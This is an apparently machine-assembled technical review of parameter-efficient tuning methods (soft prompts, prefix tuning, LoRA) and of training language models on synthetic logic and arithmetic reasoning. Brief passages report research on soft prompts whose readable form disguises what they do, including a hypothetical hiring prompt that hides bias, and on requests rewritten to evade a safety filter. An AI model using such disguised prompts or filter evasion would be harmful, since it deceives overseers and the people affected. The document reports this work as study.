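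In an appendix, Hu and colleagues compared tuning GPT-3 with giving it written prompts. With a prompt containing six solved MultiNLI examples, two for each answer, GPT-3 scored 40.6%, while guessing would score 33.3%. Full fine-tuning scored 89.5%. On RTE, a smaller test of the same kind, few-shot prompting scored 69.0% and full fine-tuning 85.4%.

Here the model is the same, but the amount of information is not, because fine-tuning on MultiNLI used 392,000 examples. Hu and colleagues also trained on random subsets of them, which gives a fairer idea of what tuning can do with less data:

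| Training examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.2% | 63.8% | 48.3% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.8% | 85.6% | 82.5% | 75.2% |
| 10,000 | 88.9% | 89.2% | 85.9% | 79.5% |
| 392,000 | 89.5% | 91.7% | 89.6% | 88.6% |

With only a hundred labelled examples, writing a prompt would have worked better than tuning a soft one, and LoRA would have worked better than either. The written prompt was also a weak baseline, because nobody tried to improve its wording or the order of its examples, and GPT-3 in 2020 had not been trained to follow instructions. Prompting a 2026 model that its maker has already tuned would be a much stronger baseline.

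### Why longer soft prompts eventually do worse

Lengthening a soft prompt has improved results only up to a point, even though it adds more numbers to train. On WikiSQL, Hu and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 55.9% with 32 vectors before the input to 63.1% with 256, then fell back to 55.9% with 512. Prefix tuning peaked at 70.1% with 16 trained positions per layer and dropped to 64.9% with 64. Li and Liang had already found the same rise and fall on smaller models, where the best prefix length was 200 for summarisation and 10 for turning tables into text.

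The number of trained parameters can't fully explain the drop in accuracy on WikiSQL, because LoRA on GPT-3 stayed between 73% and 74% from 4.7 million parameters up to 600 million. Hu and colleagues suspect that a long run of learned vectors unlike any real text takes the input too far from what the model saw in pretraining. They also note that the vectors use up room that the task needs. That matters for long documents, but it can't explain the drop on WikiSQL, where the examples had 384 tokens and GPT-3 could take 2,048.

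Difficulty in training is a likely cause. In principle, a prompt of 512 vectors can do almost anything that one of 256 can, since the extra vectors could learn to have no effect. Gradient descent evidently didn't find such a solution, and Hu and colleagues describe prefix tuning as hard to optimise and very sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step). A few soft vectors can still help alongside LoRA. Adding 12 of them to a rank-64 LoRA raised GPT-3's WikiSQL score to 76.2%, the best in the study, though the same combination gained nothing on MultiNLI.

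### Reading a soft prompt

Lester and colleagues looked up the words nearest to their learned vectors and found some sensible patterns besides the answer labels. The five words nearest to a vector were usually related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Words like "science" and "technology" came up often in prompts for a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which were on nature and science.

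Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that reading a soft prompt as text can be badly misleading. They picked 62 pieces of text unrelated to the task, either instructions for other tasks or random sentences from the web. They then trained soft prompts to solve the task, with a lightly weighted penalty for straying from the embeddings of the chosen text.

Soft prompts can be trained to stay near a chosen text, so that their nearest words match it almost exactly. On five classification tasks with a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, these prompts typically lost less than 2% of their accuracy compared with ordinary soft prompts. One sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews as well as an ordinary soft prompt did, although its nearest words were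 a line of computer code. Prompts trained to stay near a true description of the task did no better than prompts trained to stay near irrelevant text.

This works because each word is the nearest neighbour of every vector in a region around it. A deep network can turn small differences within that region into large differences in output. Consistent with this, the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% on the largest.

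Khashabi and colleagues' result shows that a soft prompt's nearest words are not reliable evidence of what it does. They searched for misleading prompts, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training often produces them. They give the example of a company that supplies a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The prompt's nearest words could be a harmless description of the task while the prompt marked down applicants from a minority group.

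A soft prompt is also tied to the model it was trained on. Its vectors have meaning only in that model's embedding space, and they won't even fit a model of a different width. LoRA's B and A are likewise tied to particular weight matrices. A written prompt may lose accuracy on another model, but it will still run, and the user can read and revise it.

### What a prompt can't add to a frozen model

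Petrov and colleagues ask whether a prefix can teach a frozen model something new. Their argument concerns attention, the step in each layer that lets one position in the text draw on others. For position i, the model computes a score z for every position j and turns the scores into shares:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(zᵢᵣ)

Without a prefix, the output tᵢ is an average of vectors computed from all the positions, weighted by these shares. A prefix vector s adds a term to the denominator but does not change the numerators for the real text. If the prefix takes a share a, every other share is multiplied by 1 − a, and the output becomes a·v + (1 − a)·tᵢ, where v depends only on s.

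Suppose in the story about Florence, the model gives 60% of its attention to "sister", 30% to "Gregorio" and 10% to everything else. A prefix that takes half the attention leaves 30%, 15% and 5%. "Sister" still gets twice as much as "Gregorio", and no choice of s can change that. The prefix only pulls the output towards a fixed vector. Full fine-tuning and LoRA can change the matrices that produce the scores, so they can make the model give more attention to "Gregorio" than to "sister".

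This holds exactly within one layer. The pull changes the next layer's input, so attention can shift in later layers, though Petrov and colleagues show that this shift is more restricted than what changing the weights allows.

Experiments on small networks compared prefix tuning with weight updates. One network had learned to sort digits in ascending order, which it did by attending to the smallest digits first. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix tuning scored 0%. Another network had learned four tasks, including sorting and adding one to each digit, with nothing in the input to show which task was wanted. A single prefix vector could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger network, a prefix also combined two of the skills, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on a new task,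 counting how often each digit occurs. On a network with the same pretraining, a rank-1 LoRA with exactly as many trainable parameters as the prefix reached 92% on the counting task.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from probability theory. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor with many hypotheses about the kind of text in its input, and a prompt as evidence for some of them. A prompt can make one hypothesis more probable than another, but adding a hypothesis to which the model assigns zero probability requires changing the weights.

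Both arguments apply to written prompts as well as learned ones. How much they matter for a very large model is less clear, because web text exposes it to so many skills that few tasks are wholly new to it. The small networks that Petrov and colleagues studied had only a few skills. Petrov and colleagues later proved that some sets of weights would let a prefix produce almost any behaviour, so the limit comes from the weights that training produces, not from the architecture. The attention result also describes one pass over a fixed text, whereas a reasoning chain gives the model new text to attend to as it generates the chain.

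On GPT-3, LoRA seems mostly to have strengthened skills the model already had, though it can also add new ones. Hu and colleagues examined the update to one matrix in the middle of the network and found that it amplified, by a factor of about 20, directions that the frozen matrix contained but hardly used. That would explain why rank 1 was enough to score 73.4% on WikiSQL. They expected a low rank to fail on a task further from the pretraining data, such as one in a language the model had never seen.

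### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives the most detailed account of when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. Its experiments covered open Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, with a range of learning rates for every setting. On an instruction dataset and a reasoning-chain dataset, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at the same pace. Low-rank LoRA kept pace at first and then slowed, and it slowed sooner at lower ranks.

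Thinking Machines explains this by capacity. Earlier work suggests that a network can store about two bits per trained number, and a language model typically needs about one bit per token to memorise its training text. The 20 million tokens of kinship stories in the example above would therefore need at most 20 million bits, while a rank-4 LoRA on GPT-3, with 18.9 million trained numbers, could store nearly 38 million. Datasets large enough to resemble pretraining exceed LoRA's capacity, so it falls behind on them.

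LoRA also falls behind full fine-tuning when training uses large batches. On 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap grew with the batch size, and raising the rank didn't help. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, and many people copied them, but Thinking Machines got clearly better results by applying it to the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights. Attention-only LoRA did worse even with the same number of trainable parameters.

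LoRA matched full fine-tuning, even at rank 1, when reinforcement learning rewarded an 8-billion-weight Llama model for correct answers to school and competition mathematics problems. With common methods, each attempt yields a single score, so it carries roughly one bit of information however long the text is. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for that model has 3 million parameters. On a larger set of harder problems with Qwen3-8B, both LoRA and full fine-tuning also led the model to write longer reasoning chains, in which it checked its work and backtracked.

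Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so outside evidence is useful. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the smaller Qwen3-4B, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though only with small datasets. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the developer kalomaze describes adding LoRA to the training library prime-rl and agrees that the main limit is how much information each example carries.

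Other studies have found LoRA slightly behind. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of about two points over more than 100 tasks. The paper's own experiment, from October 2026, shows how such a gap can arise. The researchers trained models with 400 million weights to label a user's request as safe or unsafe, repeated each run with 15 random seeds, and decided beforehand to count a difference within two points as equivalence.

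The first comparison used standard learning rates, which were ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, but the 90% confidence interval for the gap, 1.2 to 3.0 points, was too wide to settle the matter. When each method used the best rate found in a search, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. LoRA's best rate was again ten times that of full fine-tuning. Both standard rates had been four times too high for this task, which barely affected full fine-tuning but lowered LoRA's score by about two points. At five times the standard rates, LoRA fell to 68% and full fine-tuning only to 83%.

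Alderete and colleagues ran this search on only one of their two models, an encoder, which reads the whole input at once and outputs a label. On the other, a decoder that generates text as GPT-3 does, LoRA stayed nearly three points behind full fine-tuning at the standard rates. Training the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised LoRA's score by 4 points to 82.7%, level with full fine-tuning, whereas adding a sentence of the same length with no content did not raise it. Because the reason came after the verdict, it couldn't affect the verdict during the test and helped only by giving the model more to learn from in training.

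In the same study, Alderete and colleagues prompted Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a model about 20 times larger than the small models they trained, to make the same judgement with no training on the task. It scored 77% to 79%, against 78% to 85% for the small models after training on 29,095 examples. The prompted model often did better on requests from other sources. It wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of harmless requests that merely looked dangerous, while the small models flagged 27% to 66%. It also did better on requests that a program had rewritten to slip past a filter. As with GPT-3 and T5, both the model and the method differed. Tuning Ministral with LoRA would have separated their effects, but Alderete and colleagues only prompted it.

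## What happened when models were trained on symbolic proofs?

Models trained on logic problems that a program had written and solved usually scored above 95% on new problems from the same program. They often did much worse when the problems got longer, or when a different program wrote them. Training a model to make one inference at a time, and running it in a loop, removed most of the drop in performance on longer problems.

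### Judging statements from English rules

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, gave a model facts and rules in plain English and asked whether another statement follows from them. In one problem, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green. Concluding that Bob is green takes two inferences, so the question has depth 2. Each problem has its own random rules, so the model can't memorise them as it can the fixed rules of kinship. Any statement that the facts and rules don't prove counts as false.

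Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a Facebook model with about 355 million weights, to output only "true" or "false". After training on questions up to depth 3, it scored 99.3% on new questions of the same kind and 97.6% on questions of depth 5. This apparent length generalisation depended heavily on the training mix. The same model trained only up to depth 2 scored 37.2% at depth 5, worse than guessing. Trained only on questions that needed no inference, it scored 11.2%, because it had learned to call a statement false unless the text contained it, and the answer to most of the deep questions was "true".

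Clark and colleagues also tested the model on slightly altered problems. For each true statement, they deleted one sentence that its proof needed, which should have changed the answer to false. The model changed its answer 81% of the time. When they deleted an irrelevant sentence instead, it correctly kept its answer over 99% of the time.

Clark and colleagues also wrote a few rulebases by hand. On the largest, about an electrical circuit, the model trained up to depth 5 scored 76.7%, while the model trained only up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Most errors were on a type of question their generator had hardly ever produced. They claimed only that their model could reproduce the answers of a formal reasoner, and left open whether it was reasoning.

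### Kinship proofs, forwards and backwards

Gontier and colleagues wanted the model to write the proof as well as the answer. They trained on 300,000 kinship stories of levels 2, 4 and 6, and tested on 10,000 stories at each level from 2 to 10. Their main models started from random weights, with 2.5 million for stories in template sentences and 3.5 million for stories online workers had written. GPT-3 is at least 50,000 times larger.

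To find how Florence is related to Betty, the short forward proof first uses the facts about Gregorio and Natasha to conclude that Gregorio is Betty's grandson. It then uses the fact that Florence is his sister to conclude that she is Betty's granddaughter.

The short backward proof has the same two steps in reverse order. It starts with the conclusion about Florence, then justifies the claim about Gregorio that the conclusion relies on. A model writing this proof has to solve the whole problem before its first step, because it has no earlier steps to build on.

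A program writes the long forward proof by combining any two known facts it can until it reaches the answer. For this story, it adds a step that the short proof doesn't need, that Florence is Natasha's sister. The long backward proof lists the same steps in reverse. A fifth group of models trained with the word "none" in place of the proof, so they learned to answer directly.

On template stories, nearly all the models answered well at levels 2 to 6, including levels 3 and 5, which they had not trained on. Only the short forward format did poorly there. Accuracy fell from level 7 up in every format. On the workers' stories, accuracy fell steadily as the level rose, and no format generalised well.

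The models' proofs were worse than their answers. The models largely failed to write valid proofs at any level missing from training, even at level 3, where the proof is shorter than many they had trained on. They must therefore often have given a right answer after an invalid proof. Gontier and colleagues warned that such a model may produce its proof separately from its answer, giving users a false sense of explanation.

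Backward proofs were harder to write correctly than forward ones, but they usually led to better answers. Gontier and colleagues attribute the better answers to where the answer appears in the text. In a backward proof it is in the first step, so its position depends only on the length of the story. In a forward proof it is in the last step, so its position also depends on the length of the proof, and small Transformers (the type of network behind all these models) seem to rely heavily on position. Long proofs were easier to write than short ones, perhaps because the program builds them in a more regular way.

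On template stories, the models that gave an answer without a proof tended to be the most accurate. One explanation, favoured in the paper's abstract, is that Transformers have efficient internal ways of solving these problems. Another is that a model is misled by its own invalid proofs. To test this, Gontier and colleagues gave the models the true proof and asked only for the answer. Every model trained on proofs then beat the answer-only model at levels 2 to 6, so the poor quality of the generated proofs had caused much of the harm.

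Accuracy still fell at higher levels, even though the true proof contains the answer and the models only had to copy it. So part of the length problem is that they couldn't reliably find a word that was further along in the text than in any training example, which has little to do with logic.

According to the appendix, models tested on the original version of the benchmark scored about 99% on the levels they had trained on and about 0% on the others. The gap was partly due to names, because only 24% of the people in the level-3 test stories had appeared in training. Gontier and colleagues replaced the names with a pool of 20 markers, and all the results above come from the corrected data.

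They also trained a model with 145 million weights, 58 times as many as the main model. On template stories with short backward proofs, it generalised almost exactly as well as the main model, and no better than the version of the main model that skipped the proof.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2, which has about 125 million weights and was pretrained on web text, on the workers' stories. It generally did better than the same network trained from scratch. The gain was negligible with short forward proofs and larger with backward proofs or no proof. On this task, pretraining on ordinary text helped more than extra size did, though not enough to solve it.

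### Why the number of rules gives away the answer

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that, on one set of problems, small models do not fail for lack of capacity to follow the rules. The problems use fixed wording and are all about a person called Alice. Each consists of facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("If smart, then evil") and a query ("Alice is evil?"), with 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and a depth of at most 6.

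Zhang and colleagues first worked out by hand a set of weights with which BERT, a Google model from 2018, solves every such problem. The first layer turns the text into a list of rules, with each fact treated as a rule that always applies. Every later layer makes one round of inferences. Its attention step copies the truth value of each rule's conclusion to every place where the same adjective appears as a condition, giving at least 0.8 for true and at most 0.2 for false. Each rule has three condition slots A, B and C, and unused slots count as true. The layer then computes

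10 × [ReLU(A + B + C − 2.3) − ReLU(A + B + C − 2.4)]

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If all three conditions are true, the sum is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the rule's conclusion becomes true. If any is false, the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. A 12-layer BERT can make ten rounds of inferences in this way, and the hand-built version got every problem right.

They then trained an ordinary BERT on examples from two generators. The rule-first generator picks facts and rules at random and computes whether the query follows. The label-first generator sets which adjectives are true of Alice and then picks rules that fit. Either can produce any problem in the set. They generated 560,000 examples with each and split them between training and testing.

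| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Altered label-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

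The same procedure solves all of these problems, so a model that had learned it would not fail when the generator changed. A model trained on both generators still failed this way, scoring 95.6% at depth 6 on fresh examples from the mixture but 55.2% after Zhang and colleagues altered the label-first generator to give each true statement more alternative proofs.

They traced the failure to statistical features, which are surface properties of a problem that predict its answer. The simplest is the number of rules. In this kind of logic, adding a rule can make a new statement provable but can never make a proved one unprovable, so with the facts held fixed, a problem with more rules is more likely to have "true" as its answer. Among rule-first problems, 49.9% of those with 38 rules were true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model could therefore get nearly 93% of the 80-rule problems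 right by counting rules. The pattern also exists in the label-first data but has a different shape, so a habit learned on one set leads to errors on the other.

To show that BERT used the number of rules to predict the label, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced training set in which, for every number of rules up to 80, half the problems were true. At depth 6, the original model scored 95.5% on ordinary rule-first problems and 88.3% on balanced ones. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on label-first problems at that depth, up from 57.3% for the original, but most of the gap between rule-first and label-first problems remained.

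Many other features remain. More facts also make "true" more likely. Rules with more conditions make it less likely, because a rule applies only when all its conditions hold. Features can combine into stronger ones, and some may be too complicated for a person to think of.

Removing several of these correlations at once quickly increases the amount of data needed. If a share q of the problems with some property have the rarer answer, balancing the answers keeps only a share 2q of those problems, so 1/(2q) times as many must be generated to end up with the same number. Of the rule-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so balancing them takes about 5.5 times the data. If the rules also have a certain average length, 97.5% are true and balancing takes 20 times the data. With exactly 58 rules as well, 99.1% are true and it takes 55.6 times the data. These figures are for one combination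 of values, and others can require more.

Editing problems is more efficient than discarding them. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes turning an unprovable problem into a provable one by adding a rule that completes a proof and deleting another rule with the same conclusion. The two versions have the same number of rules but opposite answers. This greatly weakened the correlations between surface features and answers, though more complex combinations of features may still predict the answer.

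The evidence that BERT relied on shortcuts is strong, but it applies to a model that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The rule-first model also did well at shallow depths, scoring 99.3% on label-first problems of depth 2. It may have learned something close to the right procedure for short proofs and used counting for long ones.

### One inference at a time

If a model is reliable for one or two inferences, a program can have it make one, add the result to the facts and repeat. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) compared this with generating the whole proof at once, using T5 with 11 billion weights and the same kind of English rules as in Clark's work.

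The whole-proof model received the facts, the rules and a question, and produced the answer and its full proof. The one-step model received only the facts and rules, and produced a single new fact along with the rule and facts used to derive it. A problem that implied three facts became four training examples. The first three each had one new fact as the target, which was then added to the text of the next example. The fourth, with all three facts in its text, had "None" as its target. During testing, a program ran the model repeatedly until it produced "None", then looked for the question among the facts and assembled the proof from the steps.

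Both models trained on problems up to depth 3. A proof counted as correct only if it matched a reference proof exactly.

| Depth of question | Correct proofs, whole proof at once | Correct proofs, one step at a time | Correct answers, whole proof at once | Correct answers, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 95.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 91.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 93.4% | 90.4% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
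| 4 | 69.9% | 88.9% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 27.4% | 87.8% | 72.9% | 98.9% |

The whole-proof model wrote slightly better proofs than the one-step model at the depths it was trained on, but its accuracy collapsed at greater depths. When Tafjord and colleagues trained it up to depth 5 instead, it scored 89.3% at that depth, so it could learn longer proofs when given examples. The one-step model's accuracy barely changed with depth, because each request was for a single inference, as in training, and the surrounding program handled the length of the proof.

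The one-step model also did better on the hand-written problems about birds and electrical circuits, getting 97.0% of proofs correct compared with 84.5% for the whole-proof model. It did so even though it had trained only on problems up to depth 3, while the whole-proof model had trained on problems up to depth 5.

Tafjord and colleagues also checked whether the whole-proof model's answers were consistent with its proofs, by asking it about each step as a separate question. After training up to depth 3, it wrote correct proofs for 27.4% of the depth-5 questions but confirmed every step for only 13.8%. This gap can't arise with the one-step model, because its proof is the record of the inferences it made.

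One drawback of the method is that the program derives everything that follows from the facts before it uses the question, and some problems imply 21 new facts. Each new fact also makes the input longer, and T5's default limit was 512 tokens. Tafjord and colleagues suggest working backwards from the question to avoid needless inferences, though that would also need some control over the search.

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) offers a reason this kind of training might work. It shows that reasoning can emerge from ordinary next-token training when the data has "de Bruijn structure", which roughly means that what comes next depends on a short recent stretch of text and very little on how the text got there. With less of this structure, according to the paper, models move towards statistical pattern matching. One-step proofs have a similar property,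 because the next inference depends on which facts are known and not on the order in which the model found them.

### Letting a program check and finish the proof

A model looped this way still makes every inference itself. In a hybrid system, a symbolic prover, which is a program that applies the rules of logic exactly, makes the inferences, and the model only suggests where to search. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025) built one for syllogisms, arguments made of statements such as "all a are b" and "some a are not b", in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*.

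Two models, a small version of T5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, were first fine-tuned to pick out the premises that a conclusion needs from a list of about 40. The statements used invented words, so the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the subject. On new lists, both models chose the right premises 94% of the time.

To test the effect of length, either the five shortest or the five longest chains of "all a are b" statements were left out of training. Models that had seen no long chains scored 80% and 82% on them, about the same as models that had (79% and 83%). Long chains were harder for all the models, and extra training examples didn't help much.

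The results on short chains were more surprising, because a person who could follow a long chain would find a short one easier. On short chains, T5 scored 99% and GPT-4o-mini 98% when their training included short chains, but 84% and 76% when they had trained only on longer ones. In one type of syllogism, all a are b, all c are d, and some a are not d, so some b are not c. On short versions of it, GPT-4o-mini scored 91% after training on all lengths and 20% after training only on longer ones.

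Some of these errors were harmless. GPT-4o-mini sometimes listed all the premises it needed plus a few extra, and counting those answers as correct raised its score on short chains by about nine points. When the models missed a premise, they often invented one that wasn't on the list, usually because they had confused two types of syllogism.

In the hybrid system, the prover first looks for a proof using only the premises the model suggests. If it finds none, it starts again with the full list. A second fine-tuned model suggests statements to try for a proof by contradiction, and these suggestions affect only the order of the search. A bad suggestion therefore slows the search but can't produce a false proof or cause the system to miss a true one.

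The prover alone needed about 500,000 steps (10^5.7) for a typical proof, and about 250 (10^2.4) with the models' help. When the models had trained only on longer chains, the prover needed about 500 steps with GPT-4o-mini's suggestions and 1,300 with T5's, so even a fairly unreliable model saved a great deal of work. But Vargas Guzmán and colleagues compared the system with a deliberately basic prover, and the models would probably save less work if the search algorithm were better. A hybrid also needs its problems in a form that the prover can read, which is easy for syllogisms with fixed wording and much harder for a story about a family.

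### Reasoning without written steps

A model that writes out its reasoning still has to choose each step, and a bad choice can lead to a dead end. Suppose Bob is Alice's father, Carol is Bob's mother and George is Bob's father, and the task is to prove that Eve is Alice's great-great-grandmother. To choose Carol for the next step, the model must search far enough ahead to find Eve among Carol's ancestors rather than George's. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, use "lookahead" for the number of steps the model must search, which is 3 here. They trained models to name the correct next step without writing out any reasoning first.

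The training data came from a generator that uses invented words and can produce problems with any lookahead. A curriculum started with short lookaheads, raised the limit by a fixed amount whenever the model reached 98% accuracy, and kept some easier problems throughout. The number of invented words rose with the lookahead. For comparison, a second copy of the model trained on the full range of lookaheads from the start.

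With lookaheads up to 128, both methods reached 98%, but the curriculum took 1.25 to 2.27 times less computation. With lookaheads up to 256, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, reached 98% with the curriculum and stuck at about 45% without it. The curriculum reached 256 when the limit rose by 8 at a time. With increases of 64 it stalled at 128, and with increases of 1 it was still at 145 when the same computing budget ran out.

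The hand-built BERT makes one round of inferences per layer, which is too few for a search of 256 steps, and Qwen3-0.6B has only 28 layers. Qwen may have learned to join stretches of the path in parallel, since doubling a path's length eight times reaches 256 steps. Or it may have found a shortcut in the data. The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so they can't show which.

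Progress slowed as training went on. With an increase of 1, the lookahead L that Qwen3-0.6B reached closely followed

L = 324 × [1 − exp(−(C / 770,000)^0.547)]

where C is the computation spent, in units of 10^15 operations. This gives about 146 for C = 300,000, and doubling the computation adds only about 43 more. Huang and colleagues read the 324 as a likely ceiling for this model. It is an extrapolation, however, and depends on the training schedule, since raising the limit by 8 at a time reached 256 much sooner than this curve would predict.

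The skill carried over only slightly to other tests. Huang and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, up to a lookahead of 48 and tested it on 14 reasoning benchmarks it had not been trained on. On 11 of them, it beat the model trained without a curriculum. The biggest gain, from 40.6% to 54.9%, was on the ProofWriter problems in which a statement can also be "unknown". It scored 60.0% against 58.8% on Clark's problems and 28.6% against 26.7% on kinship stories, differences small enough to be chance. Each figure comes from a single training run. RoBERTa had scored 99% on Clark's problems after training on them, so most of its score probably came from practice on the same kind of problem.

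### How much depended on model size

Huang and colleagues also tested what size and pretraining contribute by running the curriculum on Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. Larger models could search further without writing anything down. The smallest, with 160 million weights, never got past a lookahead of 9. The fitted ceilings for the others were 51 at 410 million weights, 82 at 1.4 billion and 235 at 2.8 billion.

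Pretraining mattered as well. Qwen3-0.6B had a fitted ceiling of about 120 when trained from random weights, compared with 324 when pretrained, and it needed 117 times more computation to reach a lookahead of 35. The tiny kinship models of 2020 were neither large nor pretrained, so their poor results at level 10 are weak evidence of what a large pretrained model could learn from the same proofs.

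Kinship stories in ordinary prose are still hard for mid-sized models. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested a frozen 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the workers' stories, with chains of 2 to 10 relationships. The model scored 33.3% when it reasoned step by step. The paper then trained a small extra component on short chains. For each pair of people named near each other, the frozen model output the relationship it read and its estimated probability, and the component combined these outputs. This raised the score to 64.6%.

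When the component received the relationships directly instead of the text, it got every story of five to ten relationships right, so its mistakes on the stories came from reading the text, not from combining the relationships. The most advanced reasoning models, which write long reasoning chains before they answer, and GPT-4o with hand-written kinship rules both score above 64.6%.

Training on synthetic logic can help mid-sized models with kinship problems too. *SLR* (2025) tuned several on program-generated logic problems, and their accuracy on the kinship benchmark rose by 6.6 points on average. One of them, with 8 billion weights, beat DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model of the same size, on four of six versions of the benchmark. It wrote 11,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote 8.1 million.

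Larger models still tend to learn shortcuts. T5, with 11 billion weights, failed on most proofs that were two steps longer than those it was trained on, and GPT-4o-mini failed on short syllogisms after training on long ones. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) found similar failures in the best reasoning models of July 2025. They changed well-known puzzles so that the answer became trivial. The models often got these easy versions wrong, even when they could solve differently worded problems that required the same logic. A likely cause is that the wording was so similar to the original puzzle that the models gave its usual solution.

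Developers have since released much stronger models. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), written the same summer, observes that newer models often fix the failures researchers report. The paper adds that it was unclear whether such fixes change how the models reason or only cover the reported cases.

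## Do large models learn to reason in steps better from training or from examples in the prompt?

In experiments from 2021 to 2024, models fine-tuned on worked steps were nearly perfect on problems of the sizes they had trained on, but usually failed on larger ones. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt gave lower accuracy that fell less as problems grew, though only in very large models and only when the examples suited the task.

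### Long addition on a scratchpad

A program can generate worked arithmetic as easily as kinship proofs. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, used it to train models to write out their working before the answer, in a stretch of text they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad has four lines:

| Line | Digits still to add | Sum so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 9 + 5 7 | | 0 |
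| 2 | 2 + 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | | 8 6 | 0 |
| 4 | | 0 8 6 | |

By line 2, the model has added 9 and 7, written the 6 and carried the 1. By line 3, it has added 2, 5 and the carried 1. In line 4, it puts the last carry in front, and then it gives its answer, 86. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that answers immediately does no more computation for a ten-digit sum than for a two-digit one. With a scratchpad, a longer sum gets more tokens and so more computation. The model can also read the carry from its own text as a definite digit, instead of keeping it in internal numbers where small errors can build up.

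Nye and colleagues trained models of 2 million to 1 billion weights on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models learned to add with a scratchpad, where they write out intermediate steps, while models trained without one failed at every size. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, models with a scratchpad improved steadily as they got larger, while models without one failed completely. Models trained first with a scratchpad and then to answer directly did no better than models that had never used one, so the benefit came from having the steps in the text during the test.

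Two other tasks allow a first comparison between training and prompting. In one, models evaluated a polynomial, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, by writing down each term before the total. In the other, they predicted the output of a short Python program by writing out each line as it runs, along with the value of every variable.

| Task | Prompt, answer only | Prompt, with steps | Fine-tuning, answer only | Fine-tuning, with steps |
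|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 8.8% | 20.1% | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Short Python programs | 11% | 26.5% | 20% | 41.5% |

Writing out the steps helped with both fine-tuning and prompting, and fine-tuning beat prompting on both the polynomials and the Python programs. On the polynomials, the fine-tuned model had 8 billion weights, compared with 137 billion for the prompted one. However, it trained on 10,000 solved polynomials, while the prompt contained only four. The prompted score on Python programs depends on lenient marking. The three examples in the prompt stored the final result in a variable called "output", but the model kept using the program's own variable name, so it scored about zero under strict marking.

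Fine-tuning a model to reason in steps needs a lot of data. When Nye and colleagues trained a model on execution traces of programs that solve 374 human-written problems, it got 5.1% of the test tasks right, compared with 10.3% for a model trained to answer directly. They then had the model write 17,000 more programs and ran them to get correct traces. Training on these as well raised the score of the model that used traces to 17.3%, and adding millions of examples from other collections raised it to 26.6%. An interpreter produced all these traces automatically, which is possible for code but not for most kinds of reasoning.

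### Training on every multiplication up to a certain size

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, asked whether enough training would teach GPT-3 a general method. They listed every multiplication problem up to three digits by three and four digits by two, about 1.8 million, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80% of them, keeping 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on problems up to three digits by two with the long multiplication written out. These take about 250 tokens each, compared with about 20 for a problem with only its answer.

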